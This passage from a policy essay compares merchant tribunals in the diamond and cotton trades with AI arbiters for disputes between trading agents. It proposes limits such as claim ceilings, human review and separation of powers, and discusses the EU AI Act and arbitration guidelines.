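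The cotton trade has had private tribunals since the mid-1800s. Its Board of Appeals normally consists of one arbitrator appointed by the merchants' association and one by the mills'. The two can appoint a third if they disagree, but this was never needed in the 28 cases the board heard from 1975 to 1996. The board sends its opinions to every member of both associations with the parties' names removed. A victim of a broken contract gets only the difference between the contract price and the market price plus half a cent a pound, and nothing for lost business. The traders' own sanctions can also be mild. Bernstein describes merchants who refused to deal with an offender for a while or spread a little negative gossip, then resumed cooperating.

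Both tribunals had real power over their members, because a dealer or merchant who left the association lost access to much of the trade. But they mostly used it on people who had joined voluntarily, knew the rules and had some say in who judged them. The groups were also small, and their members dealt with each other repeatedly and shared the customs of one trade, which helped keep that power in check.

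### Would the same restraints work among agents?

The diamond club knew its members personally. It posted each applicant's picture for ten days so that members could object, then put new members on probation for two years. The Memphis exchange had only about 90 firms. By contrast, anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004.

Technology can partly replace a small group. In 1992, Bernstein already saw the diamond trade starting to rely less on personal ties and more on communications that spread reputations easily among strangers. Agents could take this shift much further. But a reputation score doesn't replace the power that dealers in a small group had to vote out arbitrators they knew. A buyer who distrusts a model has no vote on whether a marketplace keeps using it.

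Agents' principals may deal with the same marketplace thousands of times, but often only as buyers or only as sellers. Diamond dealers did both, so a rule that favoured sellers would help each dealer in some deals and hurt them in others. The retailer, by contrast, only buys data, and the data company only sells it. Cotton merchants and mills were divided in the same way, and repeat dealing was not enough, so the cotton trade let each side appoint an arbitrator and veto new rules. Buyers in agent markets have no comparable organisation.

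Custom gives the least reassurance. Diamond dealers know that the words "mazel u'broche" seal a deal, and the cotton rules define "prompt", "raingrown" and "long staple". But agents buy everything from product records to hotel rooms, and their principals may have no common understanding of "clean". A general language model would have to supply one from its training, so it would be creating the custom it was supposed to apply. A narrow trade could avoid this. If data sellers and their customers agreed on definitions, as the cotton traders did, an AI arbiter could follow those rules and would have much less room to make its own.

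The cotton board also heard very few cases. An arbiter with 10 million disputes a year would decide the board's 28 in about a minute and a half. Both tribunals sometimes refused to decide. The diamond club can turn away disputes that involve complicated statutory rights, which leaves the dealers free to go to court. In 1981 the cotton board declined a case because it did not want to "act as a general referee" for the market. A company that earns a fee from every dispute has little reason to turn one away, and a language model asked what "clean" means will almost always give an answer.

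## Which limits would keep an AI arbiter from acting as a court?

Agents that trade with strangers can't rely on the personal ties that restrained merchant tribunals, so the limits on an AI arbiter would have to come from its contract, the payment protocol or the law. Six limits could help, but each has a drawback, and most can fail without anyone breaking a rule.

### Small claims on narrow subjects

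A limit on claim size keeps the arbiter away from disputes that a court might hear and caps the direct cost of one bad ruling. Stone's draft protocol sends disputes over purchases above $1,000 to humans. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, an early draft of a standard for agents' legal terms, gives the same figure as an example. It allows automatic decisions below a threshold if the seller's terms disclose the process and state the threshold clearly. Above the threshold, or when the automatic process fails, the parties must have access to a process run by people. The deal's record then specifies the institution, rules and jurisdiction that apply.

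Under this draft, however, the seller sets the threshold. The data company could choose $1 million, disclose the figure and comply. It would be better for a payment protocol or a legislature to set the threshold. Even then, a $1,500 dispute might exceed the AI arbiter's limit but be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The draft also doesn't define failure, so a buyer who thinks the automatic ruling was wrong may never reach a person.

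A ceiling on each claim also would not prevent 300,000 rulings on the word "clean" at $4.80 each. An arbiter needs a second ceiling, on how often it may answer the same open question. After 1,000 disputes over whether "clean" rules out duplicates, for example, it would have to refer the question to a panel of people. A $20,000 panel would cost about 7 cents for each of the 300,000 cases. But someone has to notice that 1,000 complaints raise the same question, and the arbiter's owner has little reason to check.

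Limits on subject matter keep an arbiter from ruling on public questions. An arbiter for data sales could decide whether a file matched its description and how much to refund, and leave fraud, competition law and unfair contract terms to the courts. Deciding which cases fall within these limits is difficult. Arbitrators usually rule first on their own jurisdiction, and a company that charges by the case will be inclined to find that it has jurisdiction. But if any objection sent the case elsewhere, a party that expected to lose would object.

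### A choice of arbiter for each deal

An arbiter is much less like a court if traders can refuse it. Each escrow contract would name its own arbiter, and no marketplace could charge traders more or rank them lower for choosing a different one. The x402 protocol comes close to this, but the seller proposes the arbiter. In a fairer version, each agent would bring a list of arbiters that its principal accepts, and software would pick one at random from the names that appear on both lists. Buyers would then drop arbiters that favoured sellers from their lists.

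Having several arbiters to choose from makes rulings less consistent, because two arbiters may interpret "clean" differently and a seller won't know in advance which one it will get. The parties may also have no real choice if only one name appears on both lists, or if ten arbiters run on the same model. Arbiters would therefore have to disclose their models, though models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

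### A human who can change the result

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) gives consumers a right to human review. Member states must apply it from 20 September 2028. A dispute body that uses automated means in its decisions must tell the parties in advance, and either party can then ask for a person to review the outcome. The rule covers decisions about whether to accept a case and who wins, but not purely administrative tasks. The reviewer must have relevant expertise and be independent and impartial, but comes from the same body that made the decision.

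The directive also lets these bodies bundle similar cases if they inform the consumers and put sufficiently knowledgeable people in charge. One person could therefore examine thousands of complaints about duplicates together, as the ceiling on repeated questions would require.

None of this would help the retailer, because the directive excludes disputes between businesses. Member states may, however, give very small businesses access to similar procedures. The directive also applies to dispute bodies that national authorities have approved and listed, so a blockchain arbiter that never applied for a listing would probably not be covered.

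Agents could make human review very expensive by requesting it automatically whenever they lose. If a review costs $30 and parties request one in 5% of disputes, reviews add an average of $1.50 per dispute. If every losing agent requests one, they add $30, which is most of the price of the retailer's records. A refundable fee would discourage automatic requests, but under the directive, procedures should preferably be free for consumers, and any fee must be nominal.

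Review can also come too late, after the escrow has released the money. To prevent this, the escrow would have to hold the money until the deadline for requesting a review had passed, so honest sellers would wait longer for payment. A human reviewer would also have to be paid, but wouldn't protect either party if they approved every decision.

A right to go to court is a stronger version of the same limit. The European Union's *Recital 56* (2023), from a law on access to data, provides that people who use a dispute settlement body shouldn't lose their right to seek redress in court. Almost nobody would use that right over $40, but it still matters because a trade association could pay for one buyer's case and get a judge to rule on what "clean" means.

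### What a human arbitrator may not delegate

A growing number of institutions have published guidance on using AI in arbitration. Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026) finds that the guidance consistently allows arbitrators to use AI but requires them to check its output, remain responsible and not delegate the decision, though it is less clear where the decision begins.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts and law if doing so could influence a decision. It also encourages them to consult the parties about any AI tool, and to refrain from using it if the parties disagree. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines prohibit delegating any part of the arbitrator's personal mandate, especially the decision itself. They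 also require arbitrators to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. California's new law on arbitrators and AI has very similar wording.

The AAA's guidance also leaves the final judgment to the human arbitrator, but the AAA's AI Arbitrator first analyses the issues and drafts the award. Under the Silicon Valley guidelines, the AAA could argue that the human arbitrator still makes every decision. That argument is weaker under Ciarb's guideline, because the system's analysis can clearly influence the result. The parties' consent would help, but even Ciarb's model agreement for parties who allow AI forbids the tribunal from delegating any decision-making to it.

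These texts don't bind anyone automatically. If the parties put one into their contract, a breach might help the loser get the award annulled, by reasoning like the Quebec court's. But the texts are written for human arbitrators, so they offer little guidance for a system without any.

### Separating the rule-writer, the arbiter and the escrow holder

A company that writes the rules, judges who broke them and holds the money has most of the powers of a small government. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing these powers among agents. Ruan calls an agent that plans, carries out and evaluates its own work a "Logic Monopoly". Under the proposal, one branch would set the rules for a job, another would do the work, and a third would check the result before anyone acts on it irreversibly. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes a blockchain built around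 this design.

A hypothetical case in the paper shows how the branches would interact:

1. A financial company's agent holds up a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodity trader because of a damaging news report from 2023. The trader's lawyers object that the report is out of date.
2. A panel of three people has 72 hours to decide. The members are the company's own compliance officer, an examiner appointed by NetX's governing organisation and a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator.
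3. The panel reads the agent's logged reasoning and finds that it correctly applied a rule covering any bad press from the previous 36 months. The panel considers the rule too strict, approves the payment and recommends an exception.
4. The company's product team reviews the exception for 48 hours. After automated checks and approval by a human board, it becomes part of the rules.
5. A registry stores the ruling, and panels elsewhere on the network can use it in similar disputes.

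The fourth step separates powers, because the panel can recommend a rule but can't adopt one. The fifth step partly undoes this separation, because panels that hear other companies' disputes can follow the ruling before any rule-writer has approved the exception. The original panel has then in effect made a temporary rule for the whole network. It is also odd that one of the three panelists works for the company whose decision is in dispute.

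*AgentCity* (2026), a related design, would probably exclude that panelist. It bars adjudicators from overruling decisions in a case if blockchain records link them to an agent that took part. It also rotates adjudicators and requires a deposit from each. Adjudicators would still have to disclose their interests, because blockchain records wouldn't reveal a friendship or a consulting contract.

A simpler version could work for the retailer's purchase. Associations of data buyers and sellers would define "clean", an independent arbiter would apply the definition, and a third company would hold the $40. The retailer would pay for three services instead of one, which would be too expensive for a 30-cent purchase. The separation would also provide little protection if the same investor owned all three organizations.

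Even separate ownership can't stop an arbiter from making rules where the associations have left a gap. If they never defined "clean", the arbiter has to choose a meaning. It could decide the case and report the gap to the associations, but they might take years to agree on a definition, as the cotton trade did with its amendments.

### Publishing decisions without creating precedents

Publishing decisions would let buyers' agents compare arbiters and let researchers look for errors that cost each buyer only a few dollars. EU law requires much less disclosure. The revised consumer directive requires dispute bodies to publish activity reports at least every two years, and the recital on data disputes calls for annual ones. Such a report could show how many cases buyers won and still not explain how the arbiter interprets "clean".

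But publishing the decisions would help turn them into rules. Sellers' agents could read 10,000 decisions overnight and rewrite their terms to match. Calling the decisions non-binding would not be enough to prevent this, since domain-name panels follow earlier decisions that don't bind them.

Keeping rulings secret wouldn't prevent such rules either, because a consistent model creates them anyway. It would only hide them from small buyers, since large sellers can work them out from their own cases. Publishing the rulings is therefore better, with precautions to weaken them as precedents. The arbiter could remove the parties' names, as the cotton board does, and decide each case without seeing its earlier rulings. It could also publish how often it has given each answer to a recurring question, so that the rule-writers can replace an answer they dislike. Some traders would object that even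 an anonymous ruling reveals their prices.

The company needs to publicize model changes separately. Before switching models, it could run the new one on 1,000 past disputes and publish how many results changed. If 40 changed and the sample was representative, about 400,000 outcomes would change in a year with 10 million cases. The test could miss a change in how the model reads a particular word if the sample contained no dispute about that word. Disputes over sales made before the switch could still go to the old model, unless its developer had withdrawn it.

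### Rulings that affect only the parties

An arbiter's ruling should move money between the buyer and the seller and affect no one else. This limit would keep blacklists from affecting outsiders, such as a florist who uses the same software as the data company.

It would also make it harder to warn people about dishonest sellers. One compromise is the diamond club's practice of exposing only dealers who defied a ruling. With escrow, few losers could defy a ruling, so few would be exposed.

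Publishing rulings makes this limit difficult to enforce. Anyone could use them to compile a private blacklist, and removing names might not help if the escrow payment is visible on a public blockchain. A marketplace could promise not to use such lists, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken that promise.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit AI arbiters, but it classifies many of them as high-risk. Annex III, point 8(a), covers AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. The Act's *Recital 61* (2024) limits this second group to AI used in procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

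The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these conditions. A human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, and a result that binds only one side is enough to put it there. The guidelines take most of their examples from courts, but they would affect disputes between agents roughly as follows:

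| AI system | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a binding award for a human to sign | High-risk | It helps to interpret the facts and apply the law |
| Drafts decisions only in small claims | High-risk | A small claim is no exception |
| Suggests a settlement that either side can refuse | Not high-risk | The suggestion has no legal effect |
| Only sorts complaints by type | Exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
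| Argues the retailer's case | Not high-risk under this heading | It works for a party |

These rules cover disputes between businesses, so the retailer would have more protection here than under the consumer directive. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and keep automatic logs. They must also inform the organisations that use the system, arrange human oversight, ensure accuracy and security, and register the system in an EU database.

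Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force have moved the start of the duties for systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. An American arbiter that decided a Dutch retailer's complaint could therefore have to comply.

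The Act might also slow changes to an arbiter's underlying model. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the model without warning could meet that definition, but a provider could avoid this by planning for routine upgrades in the original assessment.

In July 2026 the Stockholm-based SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and other arbitration bodies asked the Commission to clarify that the high-risk label applies to AI used in the tribunal's decision-making, not to an institution's administrative software. The distinction is sensible for a body that uses AI to schedule hearings, but it wouldn't exempt a system like the AAA's, in which the institution supplies the tool that drafts the award.

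Fully automated arbiters are harder to classify. Point 8(a) refers to AI that assists a dispute body, whereas GenLayer's validators decide without such a body. A platform's lawyers could argue that removing the human makes a system less regulated, though that would be a strange result. It is also unclear who the provider would be when each validator's operator chooses its own model. Recital 61 states that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but it concerns judges, and recitals help to interpret a law without creating duties of their own.

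The Act also regulates a system's quality more than its power. An arbiter could be accurate, well documented and properly overseen and still be the only one sellers are allowed to use.

### Two disputes under the full set of limits

Suppose all six limits apply to the $40 purchase. The two agents compare their lists, and software draws an arbiter that both companies accept. The claim is below the ceiling and concerns only whether the file matched its description. Ordinary code counts the 1,200 duplicates. The trade associations haven't defined "clean", so the arbiter chooses a meaning, finds a breach and orders a $4.80 refund.

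The separate escrow company holds the money for three days in case either side wants a human review. If a review requires a $10 deposit, the retailer probably wouldn't bother over $4.80. The data company might, because it sells the same file to thousands of buyers. If neither asks for a review, the escrow company pays, the arbiter publishes the ruling without names, and the data company's reputation score stays the same. The ruling could still be wrong, but the mistake would cost somebody less than $5. If this were the thousandth dispute about duplicates, the next one would go to the human panel.

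Now suppose the retailer spends $400,000 on a year's supply of records and claims the full amount back. The claim is far above the ceiling, so the companies choose a human arbitrator. AI can still count duplicates and search the correspondence if both companies agree, but the arbitrator interprets the contract and writes the reasons. A manager can testify about the phone call that no log recorded. The loser can ask a court to annul the award, and the winner can ask one to enforce it.

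The small rulings could still influence the large case. The retailer's lawyers might cite 1,000 of them as proof that the trade understands "clean" to mean "without duplicates". The arbitrator should give these rulings little weight, because they show how a model interprets the word, which may differ from what traders mean by it.

Whether the ceiling applies also depends on how the retailer bought the records. An agent could have spent the same $400,000 in 10,000 separate purchases of $40. Unless the ceiling applies to the total of related claims between the same two companies, the AI arbiter could decide every claim, and possibly the whole $400,000, before any person looked at the contract.
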